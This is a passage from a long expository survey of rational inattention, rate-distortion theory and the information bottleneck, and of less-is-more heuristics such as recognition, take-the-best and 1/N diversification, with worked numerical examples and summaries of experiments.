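Without the Pᵢ, this is the logit formula, which economists have long used to describe choices such as taking a train or a bus. They usually justified it by assuming that each person's liking for an option includes a random element with one particular distribution, although nobody had a good reason for that distribution. In Matějka and McKay's account, the randomness comes from the mistakes of someone who chose not to find out everything. The Pᵢ tilt choices towards options that looked good beforehand, and the tilt grows as the cost of information rises.

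The test on sale in the earlier bet, with its prize of 100 and starting probability of 0.6, was right 80% of the time in either state. If information costs about 72 per nat, the best signal to buy is right 89% of the time when the first state is true and 67% of the time when the second is. It is also right 80% of the time overall, but it carries 0.173 nats instead of 0.186 because it points more often to the state the agent already thought more likely. The agent pays about 12.4 for it and can expect to end with 67.6, compared with 66.6 with the earlier test at the same price per nat. Whichever state the signal points to, the agent then gives that state a probability of 0.8. It would end with the same probabilities if it had started at 0.7.

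The formula also avoids a well-known problem with the ordinary logit. Suppose a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time, and the company adds an identical blue bus. The ordinary logit predicts that the commuter will take each of the three a third of the time. A rationally inattentive commuter who knows that the buses are alike doesn't gather information to tell them apart, and still takes the train half the time.

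### Options that never get considered

Some of the Pᵢ can be zero. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, show that a rationally inattentive agent may consider only some of its options, and they give the exact conditions under which it ignores the rest. An option stays out if the average of

e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ)

over the agent's beliefs is no more than 1. For the options that the agent does choose, the average is exactly 1.

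Suppose the bet has three possible states, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and information still costs about 72 per nat. The agent names the first state 78% of the time and the second 22% of the time, and never names the third, for which the average above is 0.76. The information it buys helps it tell the first two states apart, but it is wrong whenever the third state is true, which is one time in ten. It would start to look for the third state only if the price fell below about 48. Accepting this error in advance is sensible here, but the same logic would lead governments and firms to prepare too little for rare events such as pandemics, an application of the theory that Maćkowiak and colleagues propose.

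They also apply it to hiring. An employer who expects little from a group of applicants may reject them without reading their applications, so a small difference in expectations between groups can lead to a large difference in who gets hired. Even an agent with many options may use only a few. A shop that could charge any price may do best to switch between a regular price and a sale price, and focus its attention on choosing between them.

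### Laboratory tests

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed students a screen of 100 red and blue balls and asked them to choose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time, but very few people did.

The first experiment, with 28 participants, tested whether adding an option can make people choose an existing one more often. This is impossible if people know their options and only their preferences fluctuate. The screen had either 49 or 51 red balls. One action always paid 50 points, each of which raised the chance of winning a $20 prize. A second paid a little less than 50 if there were 49 red balls and a little more if there were 51, so there was hardly any reason to look. Dean and Neligh then added a third action that paid 100 points for 49 red balls and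 nothing for 51. This made looking worthwhile, and people who found 51 now had a reason to take the second action. When there were 51 red balls, participants took the second action 55.6% of the time, up from 28.3% without the third.

In the second experiment, 52 people judged whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, for rewards of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. If people weigh rewards against a cost of information, whatever form that cost takes, they must make good use of what they learn and must not become less accurate as the reward rises. Of the participants, 81% showed no significant violation of either condition, though Dean and Neligh admit that the test is undemanding.

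A constant price per nat implies that accuracy should rise much faster with rewards than it does. If someone is right 67% of the time for 5 points, the formula gives a price of about 7 points per nat, and at that price they should make about one mistake in 700,000 tries for 95 points. People were actually wrong a quarter of the time at that reward. Averages can exaggerate the mismatch, because some participants guessed at every reward level and others were nearly perfect throughout, but the same pattern appeared when Dean and Neligh compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than a constant price predicts in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly faster in 8.

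A third experiment, with 54 people, changed the prior probabilities. The theory predicts that a person's beliefs after looking should stay the same until the prior is so extreme that looking isn't worthwhile, as in the bet. Beliefs after looking matched this fairly well, with a significant difference in only one of six comparisons, and only at the 10% level. The prediction about when people stop looking did less well. Only about 30% of the people who should have stopped always gave the likelier answer, although this was a larger share than among those who should have kept looking.

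The fourth experiment is the strongest evidence against a cost based on mutual information. Its 23 participants only had to say whether the number of red balls was above 50, and the payoff for a right answer was always the same. Under such a cost, 51 should be as easy to judge as 60. Instead, each additional ball away from 50 raised the chance of a right answer by about 3 percentage points.

### Whether people know what attention is worth

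Rational inattention also assumes that people know how much effort attention takes them. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues tested this in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (2023) by selling people tools that make attention easier. If a reminder raises your chance of finishing a task by 29 percentage points, every extra dollar of reward for finishing makes the reminder worth about 29 cents more to you. The test looks at this increase instead of the total price people will pay, which could be lower for people who find reminders a nuisance.

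In one experiment, 2,306 online workers could earn a bonus for completing a survey some days or weeks later, and said what they would pay for three reminder emails. In another, 1,465 people judged whether an image contained more correct or incorrect sums, and could pay for a shorter image or one with a more obvious answer. The table shows how much people's willingness to pay rose with each extra dollar of reward. The image figures come from the first round.

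| Tool | Increase if people valued it correctly | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders, bonus of $3 or $4 | $0.29 | $0.07 |
| Reminders, bonus of $11 or $12 | $0.16 | $0.02 |
| Shorter image | $0.19 | $0.10 |
| More obvious image | $0.26 | −$0.01 |

On average, the workers underestimated the effect of reminders by 84%. Practice didn't help with the images. In the second round the increase was 3 cents for both tools, partly because people who had happened to do as well on a long image as on a short one concluded that length made no difference. A field experiment with 1,373 students and alumni of a coding course had similar results, but its estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive. These results support Simon's doubt that an organism generally knows what its information will cost. People responded to incentives in the right direction, which is enough for many applications, but they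 misjudged the cost of information so badly that a model assuming they know it could mispredict which tools they will buy.

Other experiments question whether people direct their attention optimally. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) told participants the value of one attribute of an option, which they already knew, and they then paid much more attention to that attribute. An optimal agent should not change its behaviour in response to information it already has. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), people who would later learn from a partner with little incentive to be accurate looked less carefully themselves, when they should have relied more on their own efforts. The practice tasks may explain this, because participants practised with the same incentives as their partners, and the effect was no longer significant among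 those who correctly guessed how incentives affect accuracy.

### Disputes over the cost of information

Sims thought mutual information was a reasonable measure of the effort of using information that is already available, but a poor measure of the cost of finding out something nobody yet knows. Testing whether a new drug works, asking a focus group to choose between two packages and checking whether it is raining each yield one bit of information if the two possible answers are equally likely, but their costs differ greatly.

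Maćkowiak and colleagues defend mutual information on similar terms. By a result from information theory, it is proportional to the average number of symbols an agent has to receive under the best possible encoding, so it suits an agent that can ask any question it wants. Someone who could ask an assistant "which colour has more balls?" would find 49 against 51 no harder than 10 against 90, but someone who had to look at the balls would find it harder. They regard mutual information as a convenient benchmark and expect predictions such as "agents attend more to what matters more" to hold under other measures. Other predictions, such as whether investors should spread their money widely or specialise in a few assets, depend on which cost function the model uses.

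Economists have proposed several alternatives to the mutual-information cost, each meant to fix a particular failure. Some make the cost a power of mutual information, or replace entropy with another measure of uncertainty, to explain the weak response to rewards. To account for the difficulty of telling similar states apart, Hébert and Woodford group states into overlapping neighbourhoods and assign a cost to distinguishing states within each one. When the states form a continuum, their cost becomes Fisher information, which measures how sharply the signal changes when the state changes slightly. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) uses this cost to derive the S-shaped curves that psychologists find when they plot people's accuracy against the strength of a stimulus. A cost that combines neighbourhoods with one of the more flexible responses to rewards fit Dean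 and Neligh's data best.

Engh (2025) raises a different objection in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*. Suppose a person is equally likely to be in good or bad health and has two unlabelled insurance plans, one suited to each. An adviser who names the right plan gives the person one bit of information. To work out the answer alone, the person would need two bits, one for their future health and one for which plan is which. The usual cost function counts only one bit because it measures only the final recommendation. Engh sets separate costs for learning about the options and learning about one's circumstances, which adds one parameter to the model. His agents choose common options more often because those are easier to come across, and they never rule out an available option completely. Caplin, Dean and Leahy's result that agents ignore some options therefore depends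 on the assumption that agents know at no cost what each option is.

### Estimating the price from people's choices

Outside the laboratory, researchers see what people choose but not what they knew. A worker who turns down a job may dislike it or may not have thought it worth finding out what it involved. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* shows how to tell these apart using one observable factor that changes the payoff, such as the wage, and another that changes only the cost of learning, such as how clearly the employer describes the job. The paper applies this method to Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay, and estimates that information costs are close to zero when the description specifies both the task and how much work it involves. At the estimated costs, people take 2.6% of the tasks. Halving the costs would raise this to 8.9%, and full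 information would raise it to 12.9%. With full information, a 1% rise in pay would increase the number of tasks people take by only 0.04%, compared with about 0.29% at the estimated costs. A plausible reason for the difference is that, when information is costly, higher pay persuades people to look into jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

That method assumes that workers' prior beliefs are correct on average. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, drop this assumption and show that choices can still reveal how observable features affect payoffs and information costs. Choices can reveal the beliefs only if people don't differ in ways researchers can't observe, or if the beliefs are close to the truth. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025) extends the approach to players whose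 payoffs depend on each other's choices, with a separate λ for each player.

All three approaches assume a constant cost per unit of mutual information, the assumption that Dean and Neligh's participants violated most clearly. In their second experiment, the implied cost per unit was about twelve times higher at the largest reward than at the smallest. If the true cost has a different form, an estimate of λ made at one reward level may not hold at another.

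## Representing only the detail a goal needs

An agent can forget information it gathers for a single choice, but most agents also store a description of the world for later use and have to decide what to leave out. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out the mathematics for this problem, which is called rate-distortion theory. Economists later adapted it into the theory of rational inattention.

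Let x be the true state of the world and x̂ the agent's representation of it. A loss function d(x, x̂) gives the distortion, which is how much the agent loses by representing x as x̂. The rate-distortion function is the fewest bits that keep the expected loss at or below a limit D:

R(D) = min I(x; x̂), over all representations with E[d(x, x̂)] ≤ D

The agent's goal enters through d. Two agents that face the same world but have different loss functions should store different things.

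### Two quantities and one bit

Suppose the controller of an automated greenhouse records the air temperature and the acidity of the soil. The two vary independently along bell curves, with variances of 4 for temperature and 0.25 for acidity, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. As before, cutting a variance from σ² to s takes ½ log₂(σ²/s) bits. Each fraction of a bit removes a fixed share of the remaining error, so it reduces the loss most when used on the larger error. The controller should therefore set one error level, reduce every variance above that level to it, and use no bits on the rest. If the level is 1, temperature gets ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit and acidity gets none, so the expected loss is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

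Suppose the owner switches to plants that are sensitive to acidity, so that a squared error in acidity counts 16 or 64 times as much as before. The table shows the best use of the same single bit in each case.

| Weight on acidity | Bits for temperature | Bits for acidity | Expected loss | Loss if the bit stays on temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 16 | ½ | ½ | 4 | 5 |
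| 64 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 17 |

The weather and the soil are the same in every row. At a weight of 64, the controller performs best with no information about today's temperature beyond its average.

These figures are limits that a controller can approach by encoding many readings together. If it instead stored one bit for each temperature reading, recording whether that reading was above or below average, the remaining variance would be about 1.45 rather than 1.

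Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, studied organisms in large environments where each way of mistaking one thing for another has a fixed, randomly drawn penalty. An organism that needs high fidelity must devote more resources to perception as its environment becomes more complex. For one that tolerates more error, the resources needed eventually stop growing, probably because it can put each new kind of thing into a group it already has.

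### Confusions that follow their cost

The representation that reaches the rate-distortion limit has a simple form:

p(x̂ | x) = p(x̂) e^(−β d(x, x̂)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is how much information the agent will spend to cut its loss by one unit. With 1/λ in place of β, this is the formula that Matějka and McKay found for an inattentive agent's choices. It implies that an agent will confuse two things less often the more the confusion costs, and that the fall is exponential.

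The cognitive scientist Roger Shepard had already proposed that the chance of confusing two stimuli falls exponentially with the distance between them in a "psychological space". In *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), the cognitive scientist Chris Sims (not the economist Christopher Sims) showed that this law follows if perception has limited capacity and minimises the loss from errors. Shepard's measure of confusion runs from 0 to 1. If it is 0.5 for two sounds whose confusion causes a loss of 1, it should be 0.25 for two whose confusion causes a loss of 2.

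Chris Sims fitted the model to nine published experiments in which people identified tastes, colours, consonants, line lengths and other stimuli. Its typical error was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fit alone is weak evidence, because he estimated the costs from the same confusions that the model then reproduced. Three further tests are more informative:

- In an experiment with consonants in six levels of noise, the theory predicted how the steepness of the exponential would change with the noise, without any extra parameters.
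- In an experiment on loudness, people lost points for wrong answers. When overestimates cost more than underestimates, the costs that Sims inferred became lopsided in the same direction, and when the penalties were equal, so were the inferred costs.
- JPEG, the image format, discards detail to save space, and its loss function is known from its design. Its errors in pixel brightness followed the same exponential law.

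The loudness result shows that a goal can change how people report what they hear, but participants may have heard the sounds the same way and simply lowered their answers.

### The information bottleneck

To use rate-distortion theory, someone has to write down the loss function, and this is often the hardest part. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, give the example of recorded speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the recording and keeps all the words, but nobody can write a formula for how much each change in a sound wave matters to a listener. Their solution is to name a second variable, y, that the representation should help predict, such as the transcript. If the task is to recognise the speaker, y is the speaker's identity. The best representation x̃ then minimises

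I(x; x̃) − β I(x̃; y)

so the agent pays for every bit it keeps about x and earns β for every bit that x̃ carries about y. When β is 0, the best representation puts everything into one group. As β grows, it keeps finer distinctions.

Suppose a forager finds four kinds of mushroom equally often: large red, small red, large brown and small brown. Red ones are poisonous 90% of the time and brown ones 10% of the time, whatever their size. Recording the exact kind takes two bits. Recording only the colour takes one bit and keeps all 0.53 bits of information that the exact kind gives about poison. If the forager instead needed to know whether a mushroom fits in a basket, they should record only the size.

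Each bit of information about colour provides at most 0.64 bits about poison, so if β is below 1/0.64 (about 1.56), the forager should not distinguish the mushrooms at all. At β = 2, the best representation records the colour correctly about 95% of the time.

Tishby and colleagues find the best groups by repeating three steps:

1. Assign each x to the groups with probabilities proportional to p(x̃) e^(−β KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what x predicts about y and what the group predicts.
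2. Recalculate the size of each group, p(x̃).
3. Recalculate what each group predicts about y.

Large and small red mushrooms are equally likely to be poisonous, so the first step treats them alike. The divergence serves as the loss function, but it follows from the choice of y instead of being chosen directly. The steps always converge, but the result can depend on the starting point and may not be the best one. The steps also require the joint probabilities of x and y, which an agent usually has to estimate from data.

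Someone using the bottleneck still has to specify the goal by choosing y. The bottleneck measures relevance in bits, so if y were the state of the two hidden coins, it would not take into account that a mistake about one coin is worse than a mistake about the other. Discarding detail is also risky because the goal may change. A forager who recorded only colour cannot recover the sizes later, so an agent with many goals can safely discard less.

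### Colour words

Languages also compress. Speakers can see a huge range of colours but have only a few words for them, and the goal of a colour word is to let a listener work out which colour the speaker saw. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, compared the colour words of many languages with the best systems the bottleneck allows. The real systems were close to optimal, and a single parameter, β, accounted for much of the difference between languages. A language with few colour words may therefore still be efficient, but trade more precision for simplicity. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the analysis to words for animals and household objects. A sequence of optimal systems also matched part of the order in which languages are thought to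 add animal names.

Artificial neural networks can also produce this pattern. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one tells the other which colour it has seen. The networks arrived at trade-offs very similar to those of human languages, but this depended on their having to use separate symbols, like words. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, found that networks came closer to human systems when each generation both learned from the previous one and used the words to communicate than when it did only one of these.

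### Compressing states and learning targets

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each state. It can need less memory and experience if it treats several states as one, which researchers call state abstraction. David Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), treats this as a compression problem. Its algorithm, DIBS, uses an expert demonstrator to look for groups of states that balance compression against performance.

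Suppose a robot is copying an expert that drives straight on at 990 of 1,000 positions and turns at the other 10, and the robot spends equal time at each position. Recording the exact position takes about 10 bits. Recording only whether to turn takes 0.08 bits on average, and the robot can still copy the expert perfectly. But if someone moves the destination, the robot can no longer use this grouping of positions to decide when to turn.

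An agent can use the same approach to decide what to learn. Learning programs usually aim to identify the best action, however long that takes. *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) uses rate-distortion theory to pick a target that is easier to learn. Suppose there are 1,024 actions with payoffs spread evenly from 0 to 1, in an unknown order. Identifying the best one takes 10 bits. Finding any one of the best 128 takes only 3 bits, and its payoff is on average about 0.06 below the best. This is close to Simon's satisficing, except that the agent calculates what counts as good enough by weighing the lost payoff against the information it would need to do better.

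*Deciding What to Model* (2022) applies the idea to the agent's world model. The agent learns a compressed model of its environment that is good enough for choosing actions but may not predict everything that will happen. In the basic method, the model still describes every original state, so in an extension the agent also chooses which states to merge.

### Whether language models compress too much

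Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared human concepts with those of more than 40 language models. They used data from classic psychology experiments in which people judged how well 1,049 items fit into 34 categories, such as how typical a robin is of birds. They grouped each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words.

The groups broadly matched the human categories, with an average agreement of about 0.55 at each model's best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times larger. The models were much worse at judging typicality, and for most of them the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2.

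Shani and colleagues then scored each set of categories by adding the number of bits a category reveals about an item to the spread of the embeddings within each category. The models' groups scored better than the human categories. The researchers concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that help them reason flexibly.

The comparison favours the models because the researchers made the models' groups with k-means, which chooses groups to minimise the same spread that the score penalises. People didn't form categories such as "bird" and "furniture" for that purpose. The score also has no target variable, because the researchers had none available and used similarity between embeddings instead. Without a goal, a better score doesn't show that a representation is more useful. Among the models, the score did not correlate significantly with results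 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20). People may well keep detail because they use their concepts for many purposes, but this experiment did not test that.

### Do deep networks compress as they learn?

A neural network turns its input into a series of representations, one for each layer. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that training pushes these towards the bottleneck's limit. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), reported evidence from a small network that sorted 12-digit binary patterns into two classes. Early in training, each layer gained information about both the input and the answer. Over a much longer period afterwards, the layers lost information about the input. The researchers argued that the randomness of the training method caused this compression, and that the compression explained why networks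 do well on new data.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) disputed all three claims. The original network used tanh units, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1. The hidden layers did not compress when Saxe and colleagues used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have no upper limit. Networks trained without randomness compressed as much as those trained with it. Compression also did not go with good performance on new data. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a tanh network that compressed but still did badly on new cases after training on only 30% of the data.

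Much of the disagreement was about how to measure information. A network without noise usually gives every input a slightly different representation, so in principle it loses nothing, and the mutual information with a continuous input is infinite. To get a finite number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each unit's output into 30 equal intervals. As a tanh unit's weights grow, almost all its outputs land in the two end intervals, near −1 and 1, so the measured information falls towards one bit. ReLU outputs don't pile up at an upper limit. In a heated exchange during the review of their critics' paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that the critics did not know how to estimate mutual information.

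Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed 20 sets of experiments. Six found compression, five didn't and nine had mixed results. He concluded that what looks like lost information is often representations of similar inputs moving closer together while remaining distinct. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided the measurement problem by training networks whose units could take only a few values, which let them calculate the information exactly. The output layer always compressed. Among the hidden layers, only the last one in tanh networks compressed, and none in ReLU networks did. The measurement method therefore doesn't fully explain the original result, though the result isn't general.

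Saxe and colleagues also found support for a weaker version of the theory. When they gave a network some inputs that mattered to the task and others that didn't, its layers lost information about the irrelevant inputs, even while their total information about the input rose. This loss happened while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase.

The dispute has since moved to language models. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured how much information the representations in OLMo2, a family of open models, contain about the text before and after each point. The 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions first gained information and then compressed towards the bottleneck's limit, while the 1-billion-parameter version drifted away from it. Across 47 models from several developers, those closer to the limit did better on a set of six benchmarks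 (correlation 0.52). But the models differ in size and training, so the correlation doesn't show that compression makes them better. The method also sorts representations by their direction, so Geiger's warning may apply to it.

The results may vary for a simple reason. Ordinary training penalises a network for wrong predictions but not for the information its layers keep, so the network has little reason to discard detail. What it does lose may depend more on its shape. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how well they could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image-recognition networks. Layers with enough outputs to carry the variation in their input kept nearly all of it, however deep they were, and narrower layers kept less. Compared with random weights, training made the input easier to recover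 in some networks and harder in others.

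## When ignoring information improves accuracy

In the theories so far, an agent accepts a rough belief to save resources. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that more effort doesn't always bring more accuracy, so sometimes there is no tradeoff. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) claim that even when information and computation are free, there is typically a point beyond which more of either makes judgements less accurate, which they call a less-is-more effect. This seems to contradict Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that reasons by Bayes' rule.

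### Recognising half the cities

Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. Two-thirds of the Americans and all the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio. Those who hadn't were following what Goldstein and Gigerenzer call the recognition heuristic, which is to assume that if you recognise only one of two things, it ranks higher. The rule works when people are more likely to have heard of things that rank high, as with large cities.

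A dozen people can't establish much, but the effect also follows from arithmetic. Suppose a test consists of every pair of cities from a list of N, and a person recognises n of them. Let α be the chance that the recognised city is the larger one when the person knows only one of the two. Let β be the chance of a right answer when the person recognises both and has to rely on further knowledge. If the person recognises neither, they guess. The expected score is

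f(n) = 2 × (n/N) × (N − n)/(N − 1) × α + (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × ½ + (n/N) × (n − 1)/(N − 1) × β

Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine sisters who take such a test on the 100 largest German cities, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6. The table shows the score of a sister who recognises 50 of the cities.

| Cities recognised in the pair | Share of pairs | Chance of a right answer | Contribution to score |
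|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50.5% | 0.8 | 0.404 |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.6 | 0.148 |
| Neither | 24.7% | 0.5 | 0.124 |

Two sisters are asked which of two cities is larger, with pairs drawn from the same 100 cities. The younger sister recognises 50 of them. When she recognises only one city in a pair, she picks it, and she is right 80% of the time (α). When she recognises both, she relies on what else she knows and is right 60% of the time (β). When she recognises neither, she guesses. Overall, she answers 67.6% of the questions correctly. Her older sister, who has studied hard and recognises all 100, can never use the recognition heuristic and answers 60% correctly. The best score is 68.1%, for someone who recognises 60 cities. If α and β stay the same however many cities a person recognises, this less-is-more effect occurs whenever α is greater than β. If further knowledge were as reliable as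 recognition, the older sister would do best.

The older sister knows more names, but studying them has left her unable to tell which ones people mention in ordinary conversation. If the younger sister learned the other 50 names but remembered which ones were new to her, she could still answer half the pairs by recognition. If she got 60% of the rest right, she would score about 0.70.

In practice α and β change as a person learns. Goldstein and Gigerenzer simulated a learner who came to recognise 83 German cities in order of how many Chicago students recognised them. The learner's accuracy still rose and then fell. When the learner knew two helpful facts about each recognised city, such as whether the city had a major-league football team, it was less accurate after recognising all 83 cities than after recognising 23. With nine facts, accuracy still dropped slightly.

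Pachur (2010), in *Recognition-based inference*, asks when the effect should appear outside simulations, since the condition that α exceeds β assumes that neither depends on how many things a person recognises. People who have heard of more cities may also know more about them, which would raise β and could hide the effect. Goldstein and Gigerenzer found that 22 students chose the recognised city in 90% of the pairs where the heuristic applied. This could happen because the students used the heuristic, or because they had other reasons to think those cities were large.

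### Deciding on one good reason

A person who recognises both cities needs another way to choose, such as take-the-best. This rule compares two things using cues, which are facts that help predict the answer. The person ranks the cues by validity, which is how often a cue is right when it favours one side. They then check the cues in that order, stop at the first one that favours a side, and choose that side.

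*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the rule with a person judging which of two American cities has more homelessness. The most valid cue is whether a city has rent control, and the next is whether it has a low share of vacant homes. Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago doesn't, so the person correctly picks Los Angeles. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so the person compares vacancies and correctly picks Chicago. But New York has rent control, so the person picks it over Chicago and is wrong. The four remaining cues don't affect any of these choices.

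The usual alternative is multiple regression, which weights each cue so that the weighted sum fits past cases as closely as possible. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the two methods on 20 real datasets, on topics such as house prices, professors' salaries and school drop-out rates. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested its predictions on the other half, repeating this 1,000 times. On average, take-the-best used 2.4 cues per decision, while regression used all 7.7. Experienced decision theorists told about the contest in advance expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010) report the results in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*. They include results for tallying, which counts the cues on each side and weights them equally, and for naive Bayes, which applies Bayes' rule as if the cues were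 independent.

| Method | Correct predictions, with each cue reduced to "high" or "low" | Correct predictions, with cues kept as numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One cue at a time, in random order | 65% | |
| Regression | 68% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | 73% | |

Take-the-best beat regression only when the researchers had reduced the cues to two values. That reduction lowered each method's accuracy by more than the difference between the two, so ignoring detail within a cue did harm even though ignoring whole cues did not. A Bayesian network that estimated how the cues depend on each other took days to compute, and its accuracy was within three points of take-the-best's.

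Critics objected that take-the-best requires more effort than it appears to, because someone must first rank the cues. Ranking nine cues for 83 cities takes 30,627 comparisons. Katsikopoulos and colleagues replied by training the methods on tiny samples. With numerical cues, take-the-best reached 74% accuracy after seeing seven objects. The cue order it learned from so few objects was usually wrong, but this mattered little. Accuracy depended on knowing the direction of each cue, such as whether high unemployment goes with more or less homelessness. Ten objects were enough to get a cue's direction right about 80% of the time.

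### Bias and variance

To explain why a method that uses less can predict better, Gigerenzer and Brighton split the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If a method is trained many times on different samples from the same source, its bias is the difference between its average answer and the truth, and its variance is how much its answers differ between samples. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A flexible method has little bias because it can match many patterns, but it also fits chance patterns in the sample, which raises its variance.

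Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to the daily temperature in London, using random samples of 30 days from a single year. More flexible curves always fitted the sampled days better, but their predictions for other days improved only up to a fourth-degree curve and then got worse.

Suppose a chain of shops wants to estimate how far each branch's typical weekly sales are from the chain's average. The true differences have a variance of 1, and random noise adds a variance of 4 to each week's figure. If the chain ignores a branch's figures and assumes the branch is average, its expected squared error is 1, all of it from bias. If it uses the branch's average over n weeks, the expected squared error is 4/n, all of it from variance. With fewer than four weeks of data, ignoring the figures therefore gives a smaller expected error than averaging them.

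Take-the-best reduces variance by ignoring how cues depend on each other. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested a version that re-ranks the remaining cues after each one to account for what earlier cues have revealed. This version fits known cases better, but on the German city data it predicted new cases worse than take-the-best, and about as well as neural networks and other complex methods. In artificial environments where neither version had any bias, either could predict better, depending on which had the lower variance. Simple rules are therefore most likely to outperform complex ones when data are scarce and noisy.

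The advantage of ignoring information should shrink as data accumulate, though researchers disagree about how fast. Nick Chater and colleagues found that complex methods overtook take-the-best once they trained on more than 40% of the cities. Brighton pointed out that the test had included the training cases, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best was the most accurate at every sample size.

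### Dividing money equally

In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets to get the best balance of average return and risk. His method needs each asset's average return and variance, and how each pair of assets moves together, which makes 350 numbers for 25 assets. Investors have to estimate all of these from past prices. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 versions of the method with the 1/N rule, which puts an equal share in each of N assets and estimates nothing. Across seven datasets, none of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N in return relative to risk, value to a cautious investor or amount of trading.

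In *1/N*, an earlier draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) show how small errors in estimated returns can badly distort a portfolio. Suppose two assets both return 8% a year on average, with the same risk, and almost always move together. The best split is half and half. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the difference looks like a nearly riskless profit, and Markowitz's method advises putting 635% of the money into the first asset, funded by short-selling the second (a share of −535%). With figures typical of American stocks, the method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split among 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120.

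DeMiguel and colleagues used equal shares as a benchmark, not a recommendation, and expected optimising to win when there are few assets, a long record and a large gain available from the best portfolio. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again no strategy won everywhere, but rivals significantly beat equal shares on return relative to risk in 19 cases, compared with 5 in the original. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the increase to more volatile markets. The rivals won more often when they could use all the earlier data instead of only the latest ten years. Other reported wins may depend on which datasets researchers chose. Li took 13 rules from papers that claimed to beat equal shares and tested them on more than 6,000 random sets of stocks. Each rule won significantly in at most 10% of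 the sets.

Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, offer an explanation for why investing equal shares in every asset can work well. If a single common factor drives all returns and there are many assets, the risks specific to each asset average out, and equal shares approach the best possible portfolio. The rule ignores the data but builds in an assumption about the market that is roughly true. Yuan and Zhou also found that mixing equal shares with an estimated portfolio outperforms equal shares alone when there are few assets relative to the amount of data.

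### Why free evidence can still do harm

The chain of shops can mix its two options in the same way, by multiplying a branch's average over n weeks by n/(n + 4). Bayes' rule gives this estimate if the differences between branches and the noise in the figures both follow bell curves and the chain knows how wide each curve is. The table compares the expected squared errors.

| Weeks of data | Ignore the figures | Use the branch's average | Use Bayes' rule |
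|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

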